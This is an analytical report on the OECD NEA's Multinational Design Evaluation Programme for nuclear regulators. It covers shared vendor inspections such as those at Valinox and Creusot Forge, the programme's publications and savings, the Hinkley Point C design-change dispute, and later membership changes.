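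The vendor, by then called Framatome, reported that the vibration was acceptable except in the assemblies that guide the control rods, where it exceeded the limit. Framatome attributed this to the weight of the temporary measuring instruments and concluded that the results applied to other EPRs. One licensee, TVO, still repeated the vibration test at Olkiluoto 3, where it had already installed the instruments and could not be sure of receiving the Chinese results in time. Another, EDF, intended to rely on most of the Taishan test for Flamanville but decided to measure the guide assemblies again.

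Fuel damage at Taishan 1 became public in 2021. The operator had run the vibration test before loading fuel, so the test provided no direct evidence about the fuel. A regulator that relied on the test would still have needed other evidence of how fuel assemblies behave in an operating EPR.

MDEP had limited scope to follow such problems. Its members had extended the programme to cover experience from a plant's first two years of operation, but the AP1000 group still listed operational events and equipment performance as outside its terms of reference. The EPR regulators also identified work on operating reactors that went beyond MDEP's framework. When their group closed in 2021, they arranged to continue its activities under the NEA's standing committee on nuclear regulation.

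## Inspecting component factories together

Weak control of manufacturing caused some of the trouble with the AP1000's coolant pumps, and no review of the drawings would have revealed it. Regulators therefore also inspect the vendors that make important components. They can't remeasure every part, so they mostly examine a factory's quality assurance, meaning the procedures it uses to control materials, processes, measurements and records. Once a part is inside a reactor, the records may be the only practical evidence of how the factory made it.

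A few factories supply many countries, so several regulators have reason to visit the same ones. Framatome's plant at Saint-Marcel in eastern France has made equipment for the French, American, British, South African and Finnish nuclear industries, according to ASN (2021). MDEP's Vendor Inspection Co-operation Working Group tried to let each regulator make use of the others' visits. Its members kept a shared list of planned inspections and put their reports in the MDEP Library.

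### Witnessed, joint and multinational inspections

MDEP's *Witnessed, Joint, and Multinational Vendor Inspection Protocol* (2020), which nine regulators support, defines three ways to share a visit.

| Form | Who inspects | What the visiting regulators do | Who follows up problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnessed | One regulator, under its own rules | Watch, take notes and attend meetings, without influencing the result | The inspecting regulator |
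| Joint | One regulator, under its own rules, with inspectors from one other | Work as team members; the team leader must agree to their findings | The lead regulator |
| Multinational | Three or more regulators, under the lead regulator's rules | Help set the scope, inspect, and contribute to a single report | Each regulator, for the issues it raises |

A multinational inspection starts when a regulator plans a visit and others ask to join. The lead regulator decides who may come and should not let the number of inspectors make the inspection less effective. It tells the vendor which foreign inspectors it wants to bring and, where necessary, asks permission, and the vendor can refuse them. The lead regulator should also consider telling the authority in the factory's country, even if that country is outside MDEP.

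The lead regulator then writes an inspection plan around the parts the factory supplies, using suggestions from the other regulators. During the visit, inspectors follow the plan but rely on their own training and habits. The team leader combines their contributions into one report. If a problem breaches the lead regulator's rules, it goes into the report. If it breaches only another participant's rules, that participant records it separately and pursues it with the vendor. All participants may use what they learned to plan later inspections, but they must protect the vendor's information according to the strictest participant's procedures.

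### Whose quality rules apply

MDEP added multinational inspections later than witnessed and joint ones. The title of its *Witnessed and Joint Vendor Inspection Protocol* (2011) doesn't mention them. They were a more ambitious idea: under MDEP's *Witnessed, Joint, and Multinational Vendor Inspection Protocol* (2014), a team would inspect against common criteria rather than any one country's. Regulators strictly bound by law to a national inspection procedure were not supposed to take part.

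MDEP's *Establishment of Common QA/QM Criteria for the Multinational Vendor Inspection* (2015) explains how the group arrived at those criteria. The group surveyed its members, using the American quality-assurance regulation as a template. Members commonly applied an IAEA standard, almost all the European members also used ISO 9001, a general industrial standard, and Korea used the same criteria as the United States. The group compared these texts line by line with NQA-1, a detailed American engineering standard.

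The result combines mandatory core requirements, which mostly follow the IAEA standard, with essential elements, which are more detailed points for reference and draw on NQA-1. An inspector chooses a core requirement, such as control of records, and uses the essential elements to judge whether the factory's documents and workshop practice satisfy it. The 15 criteria include purchasing, staff training, corrective action and safety culture.

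By 2020, citing lessons from earlier inspections, the group based multinational inspections on the lead regulator's own full procedure, which the 2014 protocol had treated as a reason not to take part. The common criteria remained among the group's goals but no longer defined the inspection. A likely reason for the change is that a finding must rest on a rule that someone can enforce, and the first multinational inspection had already worked that way in practice.

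### Valinox Nuclear, 2014

That inspection took place from 7 to 11 July 2014 at Valinox Nuclear in Montbard, France. Valinox makes the tubes that separate the two water supplies in a steam generator. The NRC led the team. MDEP's *Assessment of Multinational Vendor Inspection of Valinox Nuclear* (2015) lists four American, two British and two French inspectors, accompanied by the MDEP secretariat.

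They checked all 15 criteria and generally found a positive safety culture, with staff who raised problems openly in meetings. The NRC issued four findings of nonconformance:

- Valinox did not store its safety-related records in an adequate place.
- It had not properly recorded what it did about surface flaws in incoming metal billets, and its checks on an earlier heat-treatment problem were also inadequate.
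- Its heat-treatment settings did not allow for errors in the temperature instruments, so metal that appeared to be just within the permitted range might have been outside it.
- It had carried out an internal audit late and left parts of it incomplete.

The NRC sent its report on 26 August. Valinox replied in October, the NRC asked for more information in November, and Valinox supplied it the following May. The NRC closed the matter on 4 August 2015, almost 13 months after the visit.

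All four findings cited the American regulation, and MDEP's assessment mentions no separate French or British findings. The NRC's *2014 Inspection Reports* list the visit among the agency's other vendor inspections. The working group acknowledged that the common criteria had fitted so well because they were based on NQA-1, and warned that they might not fit as well under a lead regulator with different rules. The pilot therefore showed that a mixed team could carry out an American inspection, but it was a weak test of whether the criteria would work under other countries' rules.

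The group thought that discussion among inspectors from three countries had strengthened the basis for the findings. It also concluded that participants should help plan each inspection, because the leader of a multinational team will probably not know what the members are good at. At Valinox, the sub-team covering heat treatment and measurement might have benefited from another person. One suggestion was for the host country's regulator to lead, to deal with cultural issues. But ASN, the host regulator in this case, did not inspect Valinox directly, even though the company supplied the French market, and was unlikely to lead an inspection there.

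### How many inspections there were

Multinational inspections remained rare. ASN counted four between 2006 and September 2021.

| Factory | Date | Regulators, with the leader first | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valinox Nuclear, France | July 2014 | United States, Britain, France | Four nonconformances |
| Creusot Forge, France | November–December 2016 | France, United States, Britain, Canada, China, Finland | 18 requests for corrective action and 14 for information |
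| ENSA, Spain | October 2019 | Not named in MDEP's annual report | None; members restricted the report |
| Framatome Saint-Marcel, France | May–July 2021 | France, United States, Britain, South Africa, Finland | No noteworthy findings |

The simpler forms were more common. MDEP's *Annual Report April 2015-April 2016* (2016) lists five joint and four witnessed inspections for 2015. American, Chinese and Korean regulators took part in the joint ones. MDEP's *Annual Report April 2019-June 2021* (2023) lists only one joint and two witnessed inspections, along with the visits to ENSA and Saint-Marcel, for more than two years, much of it during the COVID-19 pandemic.

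### How the Creusot Forge irregularities came to light

Creusot Forge makes large steel parts for reactor vessels, steam generators and other equipment. In December 2005, before the working group existed, ASN wrote to EDF about manufacturing irregularities at the forge and urged the company to watch the plant closely, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Areva bought the forge the following year.

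In April 2015 ASN announced that some of the steel in the Flamanville EPR's reactor vessel had an abnormal composition, a discovery that led to the wider scandal. ASN prompted Areva to begin a quality review of the forge that month, and the inspection company Lloyd's Register Apave audited the forge for Areva in June and July. The journalist De Clercq reported that Apave found the forge had generally organised and controlled its activities well since 2010. Apave also noted that the forge's internal audits from 2011 to 2014 had produced more than 40 negative quality findings every year.

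ASN (2016) considered Areva's review "relatively superficial", partly because it went back only to 2010, and asked the company to look further back. Areva found the irregular records in this longer search. World Nuclear News' *ASN sets conditions for Creusot Forge restart* (2017) reports about 400 components with suspect paperwork, some dating from 1965. Their files contained inconsistencies, alterations and omissions in manufacturing details and test results.

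Irregular paperwork undermines the evidence that a part is sound, although it does not prove that the part is weak. In July 2016 ASN suspended the test certificate for a steam generator at the Fessenheim 2 reactor, which kept the reactor shut down. Areva told the US NRC in its *Interim Report of an Evaluation of a Deviation* (2016) that the anomalies did not so far appear capable of creating a substantial safety hazard, but it expected to need until June 2017 to finish its evaluation.

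### What the inspectors found at Creusot

The multinational team visited from 28 November to 2 December 2016, nine months after the first irregularities had come to light. ASN's *Multinational inspection of AREVA NP in its Creusot Forge plant* shows that the visit was a response to these irregularities. The inspectors wanted to know whether Areva was reviewing its old files properly and whether its reforms were working.

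MDEP restricts its own report to members of the vendor inspection group, but ASN's letter to Areva of 31 January 2017 is public. Gazette Nucléaire, the newsletter of the French association GSIEN, reprinted it. According to the letter, Areva had studied why the irregularities occurred but not yet why its quality system and internal inspectors had missed them. The analyses of the causes were not fully independent, because Areva had either carried them out itself or set their scope and supplied the data. A programme for detecting fraud was still in preparation, and no specific checks for fraud were in use.

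The review of old files also had gaps. The checklist for parts already delivered to customers did not require reviewers to confirm that the factory had measured the parts, examined them visually and tested them for hidden defects according to the applicable rules. Areva knew that someone had altered some reports from an outside chemical laboratory and warned reviewers about this in an internal note, but the checklists did not include the warning. ASN also doubted the records of tests used to establish the temperature at which steel becomes brittle, and concluded that reading the files one by one could not show whether Areva had performed those tests correctly.

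The inspectors saw one especially worrying document, a workshop record from September 2016. World Nuclear News reported that the forge had been out of operation since December 2015, but some work must have continued. Someone had changed the record's data by hand without giving a name, a date or a reason. The forge's quality department raised the problem only after the forge's own inspector, EDF, an authorised inspection body and Areva's corporate inspectors had all checked the document and not raised it. All this happened after the scandal had become public, when everyone involved had good reason to be alert.

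### Could a joint inspection have caught it earlier?

A routine visit like the one to Valinox would probably not have exposed the falsification at Creusot. A team that covers 15 subjects in a week can read only a sample of the files, and a falsified file may look consistent. Lloyd's Register Apave had looked at the Creusot plant in 2015 and formed a fairly favourable view of its recent work. The common criteria were not much help either. They mention fraudulent items only under purchasing, where the concern is deception by a supplier, but the suspect records at Creusot were in the factory's own files.

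More suspicious inspectors could have done better by comparing the files with the outside laboratory's archived originals, interviewing staff about altered figures, or asking for new tests on the metal. ASN's 2005 warning would have given them a reason to choose Creusot and to look for irregularities there. A single regulator could have done all of this. Working with other regulators would have helped mainly by spreading such a warning to other countries that used the forge's parts, and by giving inspectors more time and more people to follow it up.

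### After Creusot

In April 2017 ASN told Areva and EDF that, before forging for French plants restarted, it would check that the improvement plan was complete and that the measures already in place had worked. ASN's *Contrôle de la fabrication des équipements sous pression nucléaires (ESPN)* (2017) records a further inspection on 12 July. In January 2018 ASN wrote to the company, by then called Framatome, about resuming forging for French plants. EDF had until the end of 2018 to finish reviewing the files for its reactors. In its report for 2017, ASN said the first reviews had raised more questions but had revealed no deviation that required repair or replacement before a reactor restarted.

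The working group turned some of its experience into general guidance. Ten regulators supported MDEP's *Preparation and Performance of Vendor Inspections* (2018), which replaced an earlier report on good practice. In 2015 the regulators had worked together on fraudulent material certificates from a British valve manufacturer. ASN later surveyed foreign regulators about how they oversee and report counterfeit, fraudulent and suspect items, which include parts with false certificates. MDEP (2021) then set out high-level guidance for regulators that want stronger systems for reporting cases and sharing information. Such systems address a weakness of joint inspections, because a warning can reach every affected country much faster than a joint team can visit a factory. But the guidance is voluntary, and reporting still depends on somebody noticing the fraud.

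The group's last multinational inspection under MDEP was at Saint-Marcel. ASN had already criticised oversight there in December 2016, after learning that Areva's supplier-inspection unit had stopped monitoring the plant in 2014. In 2019 EDF reported that parts of some welds' treated areas had not reached the required temperature range during stress-relief heat treatment. Because of the pandemic, the regulators tried a remote inspection in two stages, examining quality management in May 2021 and special processes in June and July. ASN concluded that Framatome's improvements were adequate and still under way. Remote inspections are easier for distant regulators to join, but inspectors are less likely to see anything the factory did not plan to show them.

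MDEP's Policy Group decided in 2020 to transfer the vendor inspection group to the NEA's standing committee on nuclear regulation. The group stopped working under MDEP at the end of 2021 and expected to complete the move in 2023. It planned for a wider mandate and possibly more members, since countries with no new reactors on order also buy replacement parts from the same factories.

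## Judging whether joint review saved work or improved safety

MDEP's first phase ended in 2021, after 15 years of meetings, joint papers and factory visits. If joint review worked, regulators should have spent fewer staff hours on each design, finished sooner, found faults earlier, or left vendors with fewer national versions of the same reactor. Some of these aims conflict. A regulator that hears of a fault from a colleague abroad has to investigate it, which lengthens its own review and may add another change to the design. The length of a review therefore doesn't show whether joint work improved safety, since a short review may have missed a fault.

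### What the programme published

The number of publications is the easiest thing to measure. The appendices to the *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Phase 1 Summary Report* list 39 common positions and 43 technical reports. Of the common positions, 19 concern a single reactor design and 20 apply more widely.

| Subject | Common positions |
|---|---|
| EPR | 7 |
| APR1400 | 4 |
| AP1000 | 3 |
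| VVER | 3 |
| Advanced Boiling Water Reactor | 1 |
| HPR1000 | 1 |
| Digital control systems in general | 13 |
| Vendor inspection | 4 |
| First-plant-only tests; lessons of Fukushima | 2 |
| Codes for pressure-bearing components | 1 |

Six of the 19 single-design positions are about the lessons of Fukushima, one for each reactor, and another covers the EPR's compliance with a diplomatic declaration on nuclear safety. That leaves only 12 positions on particular technical features from 15 years' work on six designs. These features include the VVER's core catcher, which holds molten fuel that has escaped from the reactor vessel.

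Much of the output also came late. In 2017 the NEA counted 24 common positions and 13 technical reports from the programme's first ten years. If both counts followed the same rules, 30 of the 43 technical reports appeared after that count. By 2017 Britain had already finished reviewing the EPR, and the United States had finished reviewing the AP1000. Reviewers could use the discussions and drafts long before publication, but the finished reports were mostly useful to later readers.

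At the 2017 conference in London, a speaker from VO Safety, which provides technical services to the Russian regulator, reported that Russia had drawn on the common positions on codes when it wrote internal procedures. A Chinese standards institute had used work by the group that wrote those positions to help reconcile the French, American and Russian rules that came with China's imported reactors.

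### Staff time

MDEP's members believed they had saved work. The summary report credits common positions with helping regulators avoid further assessment, and the EPR group's closure report (MDEP, 2021) argues that members could take "some credit" for each other's conclusions "without repeating all the work". Neither claim includes a figure for the hours saved.

Bhardwaj, India's representative on the Policy Group, told the NEA's conference that MDEP had made reviews more effective, "but not necessarily more efficient", and that regulators would gain more by sharing the actual review work. Regulators in MDEP mostly discussed reviews that each of them was carrying out anyway, so a member had the work of the meetings as well as its own review.

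MDEP took fairly little staff time. The time that the NRC planned to give it in 2009 equalled about a quarter of the work in one American certification review of instrumentation and control. In a country with a large review in progress, MDEP could plausibly have saved at least as much staff time as it used. To find out, regulators would have had to record how long their specialists spent on subjects with and without foreign help.

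The clearest savings went to companies. Southern Nuclear avoided repeating nine AP1000 tests at Vogtle, although the NRC still had to review the Chinese results. An Areva executive told the conference that one factory inspection by several regulators was more useful than several separate ones. But MDEP carried out only four multinational inspections, so they saved little in total.

Lack of staff also limited what the programme could do. According to MDEP, "other regulatory work of higher priority" was by far the biggest obstacle to taking part, and the pandemic made it worse. This difficulty is basic to joint review, because a regulator gains most from foreign help when it faces a difficult decision at home, which is also when it can least spare specialists to attend meetings and write joint papers.

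Funding rules can add to the problem. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the final report of a British government taskforce, explains that the Office for Nuclear Regulation recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates. It can bill only what it spends, so it cannot build up reserves for international work. A company applying for approval has little reason to pay for papers that mainly help someone else's review. The taskforce recommended a larger government grant for international work.

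Differences in timing and national law also slowed the work, as they had with the common positions, though members in the European Union found the legal differences slightly easier to handle because they already worked together in other groups. Meetings were in English, which some participants found difficult. The chairs varied in experience and effectiveness, and MDEP suggested written guidance for them and an introductory note for new members. Regulators could also wait a long time for permission to talk to each other. ONR told the taskforce that it had taken two years to get an export licence for its work with the NRC, and more than 12 months for its work with the Canadian regulator.

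However, members valued the personal contacts. MDEP describes the exchange of information during reviews as its most effective activity, because a specialist with a problem could quickly reach someone abroad who had already dealt with it. Much of that help would not appear in a list of publications.

### The length of national reviews

If MDEP had made reviews faster, the review dates might show it. The table gives a year by which each regulator was working on the design. Only the British and American entries for the EPR mark a formal submission, so the other rows can't be used to calculate how long a review took.

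| Design | Country | Work under way by | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPR | Britain | 2007 | Design acceptance in 2012 |
| EPR | United States | December 2007 | No certification; Areva asked for a suspension in 2015 |
| EPR | Finland | 2005 | Operating licence in March 2019 |
| EPR | France | 2005 | Decree authorising the plant in April 2007; commissioning 17 years later |
| EPR | China | 2009 | Construction and operating licences by October 2021 |
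| AP1000 | Britain | 2010 | Design acceptance in 2017, after a pause that ended in 2014 |
| AP1000 | United States | 2010 | Certification of the amended design in January 2012 |
| AP1000 | China | 2010 | First unit running by 2019 |

Finland and France did not belong to the AP1000 group.

Britain's review of the EPR took about five years. The companies submitted the design in 2007, according to ONR. The American review started at almost the same time. NRC's *Design Certification Application Review*, a web page from early in the review, shows that staff accepted the application on 25 February 2008 and aimed to issue their final safety report in May 2011, less than three and a half years after Areva applied. Areva asked the NRC to stop the review four years after that target date.

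The milestones in the table mark different things. British acceptance covers a design on paper, while a Finnish operating licence covers a finished plant, so the Finnish date includes years of construction delays. Vendors also controlled part of the timetable. Areva suspended its American application, and Westinghouse paused its British one. After the Fukushima accident, every regulator had more questions to ask.

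Even perfect dates would not show how long the reviews would have taken without MDEP. Every regulator in the table belonged to the programme, so there is no EPR review outside it to use for comparison. Comparing early reviews with later ones would not help much either, because a later regulator starts with a more complete design and can read what others have published, whether or not it belongs to a joint forum. The American, French and Finnish regulators were also sharing work on the EPR before MDEP existed.

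A better test would compare subjects within a single review to see whether specialists needed less time when they had another regulator's analysis. But that comparison could also mislead, because regulators tended to choose the hardest subjects for joint work, and those might take longest even if the foreign analysis helped a great deal.

### Faults and safety improvements

There is better evidence that regulators found more faults by working alongside each other. Finland's early questions about the EPR's control systems and Britain's questions about the AP1000's condensate both led to changes in more than one country. ONR's review of how its requirements affected the British EPR adds some less familiar cases (ONR, 2024).

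EDF and Areva had proposed wrapping the main reactor components in fibrous insulation. After a pipe break, loose fibres could clog the emergency cooling filters or collect in the fuel. ONR knew that Sizewell B used metal foil to avoid this problem. Other regulators confirmed that modern designs had moved away from fibre, and discussions in MDEP showed that they all expected designers to justify their claims about filters. The company building Hinkley Point C eventually replaced almost all the fibre with reflective metal, and the EPR2, a later French model, takes a similar approach.

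ONR already had its concern and a British example to support it, so MDEP mainly strengthened its argument. The change was still slow. ONR raised the issue before it accepted the design in 2012, but the company did not submit the formal design change until 2020. The metal insulation took up more space, and engineers had to retest pumps with the new kind of debris.

MDEP also helped arrange two visits to operating French plants, where ONR and other regulators looked at fuel-handling equipment similar to the EPR's. The visits established that the design drew on long French experience. They also helped ONR see that, in the written safety case, the companies had not examined the spent fuel pool in the same way as the reactor. The companies later proposed extra barriers against leaks.

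Some improvements came from national rules rather than foreign advice. British rules on components that must not fail led the designers to add a short length of straight pipe to the cooling circuit, which reduced the number of welds that inspectors could not fully examine. ONR understands that future EPRs will include this change. A national requirement that at first looks like a local deviation can therefore improve the standard design.

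Vendors at the 2017 conference also spoke well of MDEP. A representative of Hitachi, which was seeking British approval for its boiling water reactor, said that reviews in four countries had improved the design and that MDEP had influenced the British assessment. Westinghouse's representative thought that the AP1000 group promoted safety and standardisation. The companies spoke at MDEP's own event, in front of regulators who would decide on their applications, so their criticisms may be more informative than their praise. Westinghouse noted that regulators differed widely in their methods and timing, and Areva wanted them to promote harmonisation more actively. Another Hitachi representative hoped that MDEP would issue standard design approvals within ten years.

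All these judgements come from regulators that belonged to MDEP or companies that dealt with them. An independent auditor would first have to assemble the evidence. A member of the audience in London pointed out that no reactor had a single final report combining the national evaluations, and many of the working papers are in a library that only regulators can open.

### The dispute over Hinkley Point C

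MDEP was least successful at reducing the number of national versions of a design. The cost of those versions became a subject of public argument in Britain in January 2024, when EDF announced further delays and cost increases at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. NNB GenCo, EDF's company for the project, said in a newsletter that the design had been "substantially adapted to meet British regulations", with 7,000 changes that had added 35% more steel and 25% more concrete.

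ONR objected at once. Its *Hinkley Point C project update* (2024) refers to only "a small number of significant design modifications" that the companies had proposed by 2012 to suit British regulations. It attributes later changes to Fukushima, international expectations and experience at other EPRs. In September *The Times* reported that ONR had forced the developers to make all 7,000 changes. ONR (2024) responded that most had a range of causes, and it published its full review in October.

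ONR points out in that review that EDF's company had not blamed ONR for all 7,000 changes. "British regulations" also include rules enforced by the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive. ONR could not identify the changes individually, but believed that about 5,000 dated from the basic design work of 2014 to 2018 and 2,000 from the detailed design stage in 2019. No breakdown of the 5,000 was available. The company classed 7% of the 2,000, or about 140, as having a significant impact, which could be on cost or schedule and not necessarily on nuclear safety.

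ONR's own count was much lower. EDF and Areva proposed 82 design changes during the generic assessment and before site licensing, and some came from experience on other EPR projects or from Fukushima. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because one decision in 2012, such as adding a backup control system, could lead to hundreds of later changes to rooms, cables and cooling equipment. Counting only the 82 therefore understates the effect of British regulation, and attributing all 7,000 to it overstates that effect.

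The figures for concrete are easier to interpret. EDF's company told ONR that the main construction contract needed about 21% more concrete than an estimate made in 2010. ONR estimated that changes to buildings agreed during its assessment added less than 5% to the total concrete and steel, so well under a third of the extra concrete came from the British design review. Ground conditions at the site, new buildings and the company's own improvements probably explain much of the rest. But ONR acknowledged that it could not make a true like-for-like comparison with Flamanville.

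The amount of concrete used is also a poor measure of the work a design change takes. The new control and ventilation equipment required an extra floor on two of the four buildings that house the safety systems. ONR calculated that the extra floors used little concrete but accepted that redesigning the buildings took considerable effort. It also accepted that the agreed changes as a whole had needed more work than EDF and Areva expected.

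The strongest disagreement is over the backup control system. The taskforce's report describes 76 extra equipment cabinets in each of the two units, control panels twice the size and a design process that lasted more than a decade. Together with the larger buildings, these changes added hundreds of millions of pounds to the project. The taskforce's case study compares Hinkley only with Flamanville, but ONR's review also mentions Olkiluoto 3's hardwired backup, so Britain was less unusual than the case study suggests. ONR adds that the system would still work if a cyberattack disabled the computers, a benefit that has grown since 2012.

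ONR also argues that the companies could have challenged the changes. Under British law, a company need not adopt a safety measure if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and EDF and Areva never made that argument about any of the changes. But according to Fingleton, British nuclear companies rarely challenge a regulator because they fear delay and damage to their reputation, and many have weak financial incentives to keep costs down. EDF and Areva may therefore have accepted changes that they did not think were worth the money.

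### The taskforce's case for relying on foreign reviews

The taskforce concluded in November 2025 that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. It blamed the whole system, including overly cautious regulators, indecisive government departments and companies that accepted costly solutions. It also found that British regulators rarely recognised foreign decisions, even for components with a good safety record abroad.

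One of its examples involved Hitachi's boiling water reactor. Some ONR inspectors questioned how high the plant would lift spent fuel, citing a 30-centimetre limit at Sizewell B, a plant of a different type. Their alternatives included a ramp that would have needed a structure 230 metres long. Hitachi's joint venture with General Electric pointed to experience with the same arrangement in other countries, and ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable expense. Britain belonged to an MDEP group on this type of reactor, but foreign experience did not settle the matter quickly.

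The taskforce acknowledged that British regulators had co-operated with others but wrote that "this is not enough". It described three forms of co-operation, taken from the IAEA. In a collaborative review, regulators discuss their work but assess the design separately, as they did in MDEP. In a joint review, one team assesses the design against common requirements and reaches a joint decision. Regulators can also use a review that another country has already completed. The taskforce wanted more of the last two. It proposed that Britain decide on new designs within two years and complete licensing in one more. It also asked the government to direct ONR to use trusted foreign reviews as much as possible, with a strong presumption that ONR should focus its own attention on national or site-specific risks.

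The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, as ONR explains in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). Ministers expect to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

The AP1000's condensate problem is a difficult case for this policy because it wasn't specific to Britain or to one site, so an ONR inspector working under the new presumption would need a good reason to raise it. A joint review would carry less risk of missing such a problem if the British specialists joined the team early enough to raise it before anyone approved the design.

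## Changes of membership and the smaller groups that followed

The joint reviews that the British taskforce wanted would work only if regulators stayed to finish them, and MDEP could not require its members to stay. Regulators joined because their countries planned to build a reactor. When MDEP gives a reason for a departure, it is nearly always that this plan or the regulator's own review had ended. The programme therefore needed a rule for closing groups with no remaining work, and a way to continue when members left.

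### When to close a group

MDEP's governing bodies required a working group on a reactor design to close if it had no useful joint work in view for the next two years. The EPR group's closure report, in which MDEP sets out the test, gives three conditions:

- The group had no activity that would deliver a product within two years, fell within MDEP's remit and had enough staff.
- Nothing in the members' national plans would lead to shared work within two years.
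- The group did not expect to start any new activity of that kind within two years.

The test covers only future work, so past publications could not keep a group open. An unfinished reactor was not enough either. The EPR group closed on 31 December 2021, while Britain was still building Hinkley Point C and before the French regulator had allowed Flamanville 3 to start. Its members had reviewed their needs in 2020 and concluded that they had completed their programme, which left them more than a year to write up the results.

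The test has two weaknesses. Work that nobody can staff counts as no work, so a group could close because its members were busy. The test also depends on the mandate, which left out most of what the EPR regulators still wanted to discuss about operating reactors.

Much of this work continued in other NEA bodies. The EPR regulators considered joining the NEA's group on operating experience, and then considered setting up a separate exchange forum. According to MDEP's annual report for July 2021 to June 2023 (MDEP, 2026), their activities continued in the NEA's Working Group on Reactor Oversight. The vendor inspection group became part of a new working group on supply chains. The group on the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor had already moved to the NEA's standing committee in 2018.

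A closed group can also reopen. The EPR closure report includes detailed summaries from the five technical subgroups so that a future group would not have to repeat their work. Those summaries could be useful because Britain has since committed to building two more EPRs, at Sizewell C in Suffolk.

### Who left, and the reasons given

| Country | What its regulator left | Date | Reason given by MDEP |
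|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | EPR group | 2012 | It had completed its EPR review |
| Finland | APR1400 and Advanced Boiling Water Reactor groups | After the 2015 cancellation | Cancellation of Olkiluoto 4 |
| United States | EPR group | 2016 | Suspension of its design review |
| Sweden | EPR group, and MDEP in the same year | 2019 | Withdrawal of the Swedish EPR project |
| Finland | VVER group, then MDEP | May and June 2022 | Cancellation of Hanhikivi 1 |
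| Britain | HPR1000 group and MDEP | End of 2022 | Cancellation of its HPR1000 construction project |

Canada is the exception in the table because it left the EPR group after finishing its review, not because a project had failed. Countries that left one group could stay in the programme, as Canada and the United States did by remaining in the AP1000 group until it closed in 2021.

The explanations are brief and don't show whether anything else influenced a regulator's decision. Finland's regulator, STUK, left the VVER group in 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Hanhikivi 1, the planned Finnish plant, would have used a Russian VVER, and MDEP gives the plant's cancellation, not the war, as the reason STUK left.

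Such departures are hard to prevent in a programme that admits only countries with firm building plans, because a member whose project is cancelled immediately loses its reason to take part. The other regulators then lose its specialists and any findings it has not yet shared.

### The 2019 decision and the 2022 reform

The decision to end the first phase came before the withdrawals of 2022 and had a different cause. MDEP's annual report for April 2019 to June 2021 (MDEP, 2023) dates the decision to September 2019, when the groups on the EPR, AP1000 and APR1400 expected to finish their planned work by 2022. Finland and Britain were still members then, and the pandemic had not begun. The Policy Group approved the plans for closing the three groups in October 2020.

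Eight regulators met in March 2021 to plan a smaller successor to MDEP. They came from Argentina, China, Finland, Hungary, Russia, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, and all belonged to the VVER or HPR1000 group. Six of the other seven members (Canada, France, Japan, Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States) belonged to neither group. The seventh, India, had been in the VVER group, but it was not among the eight and does not appear in later lists of the group's members, and MDEP gives no reason for this.

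Finnish and British officials did much of the planning. Tapani Virolainen of Finland's STUK led the transition team, which included Shane Turner of Britain's ONR and met three times in 2021. Mark Foy, ONR's chief executive, chaired the outgoing Policy Group. The team kept the existing entry rules and proposed replacing the two governing bodies with one Management Board. It also decided to start without groups on general subjects, such as control systems, though members could create them later.

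The Policy Group adopted the new structure on 14 December 2021, and the board was to start work in January 2022, according to NEA's *Programme to review new reactor designs enters new phase*. Within a year the Finnish and British regulators had left the programme they had helped to design. Six members remained: Argentina, China, Hungary, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. Hungary is now the only member from the European Union.

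The six lost two regulators with long experience questioning a foreign vendor's design. STUK had been the first to challenge the EPR's control systems, and ONR had raised the problem with the AP1000's condensate. But some contact continued. Participants from Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Korea, the Emirates, Britain and the United States attended MDEP's conference in Antalya, Türkiye, in April 2023.

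### Russia's position

The OECD suspended Russia from the NEA in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia remains a member of MDEP, although the NEA provides MDEP's secretariat. China and South Africa belong to MDEP without being NEA members, so the suspension did not have to end Russia's part in the programme. MDEP's annual reports do not explain how the NEA reconciled the suspension with Russia's continued membership.

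Russia also holds the chair. At its first meeting, the Management Board unanimously elected Alexey Ferapontov, a senior official of the Russian regulator, Rostechnadzor. MDEP's annual report dates that meeting to December 2022, but this must be a mistake, because it dates the second meeting to June 2022. It is therefore unclear whether the vote came before or after the invasion. Abel González of Argentina became vice-chair at the second meeting, after STUK withdrew.

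There is a safety argument for keeping Rostechnadzor in the programme. China, Hungary and Türkiye are all building Russian-designed reactors, and Rostechnadzor has reviewed and licensed plants of the same family at home. Without it, the other three would have to rely more on the vendor, Rosatom, for information about those plants. But the arrangement puts an official from the main vendor's home country in charge of the whole programme. Regulators from vendors' home countries often led MDEP's working groups in the first phase too, but the programme then had 15 or 16 members, so there were more independent reviewers to challenge them.

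### The groups now at work

MDEP (2026), in its annual report for July 2024 to June 2025, describes four working groups.

| Group | Countries taking part | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| VVER | China, Hungary, Russia, Türkiye | Reports on lessons from preliminary safety reviews and on long-term cooling of the containment after a severe accident |
| HPR1000 | Argentina, China, South Africa | A review of its achievements and a search for new subjects |
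| High-temperature gas-cooled reactors | Argentina, China, Russia, South Africa | Testing of fuel, choice of materials and compliance with an international safety declaration |
| Land-based small and medium light-water reactors | Argentina, China, Russia, Türkiye | Reports on possible radioactive releases and on criteria for judging risk studies |

The VVER group has the clearest reason to continue. All four member countries have VVERs in operation or under construction, including four units at Akkuyu in Türkiye, and their regulators are at different stages of work on closely related designs. But the group had difficulty comparing versions of the VVER-1200, the current model, because its members' plants were based on different reference designs.

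The HPR1000 group is in a weaker position. China is the only member that has built the design, with five HPR1000 reactors in operation and 17 under construction in June 2025. Pakistan also operates the design but does not belong to MDEP. Argentina signed a construction contract in February 2022, and South Africa had not yet chosen a design, according to the 2021–2023 report. Before Britain left, the group discussed the shortfalls that ONR had found in its own assessment and the companies' plans to resolve them. The group hoped to hold its first workshop with industry in 2024 but postponed it to 2025 or 2026. In September 2024 the Management Board asked the group to review what it had achieved and consider what to do next. The group might struggle to justify staying open under the two-year test that led to the EPR group's closure, unless another member begins a detailed review.

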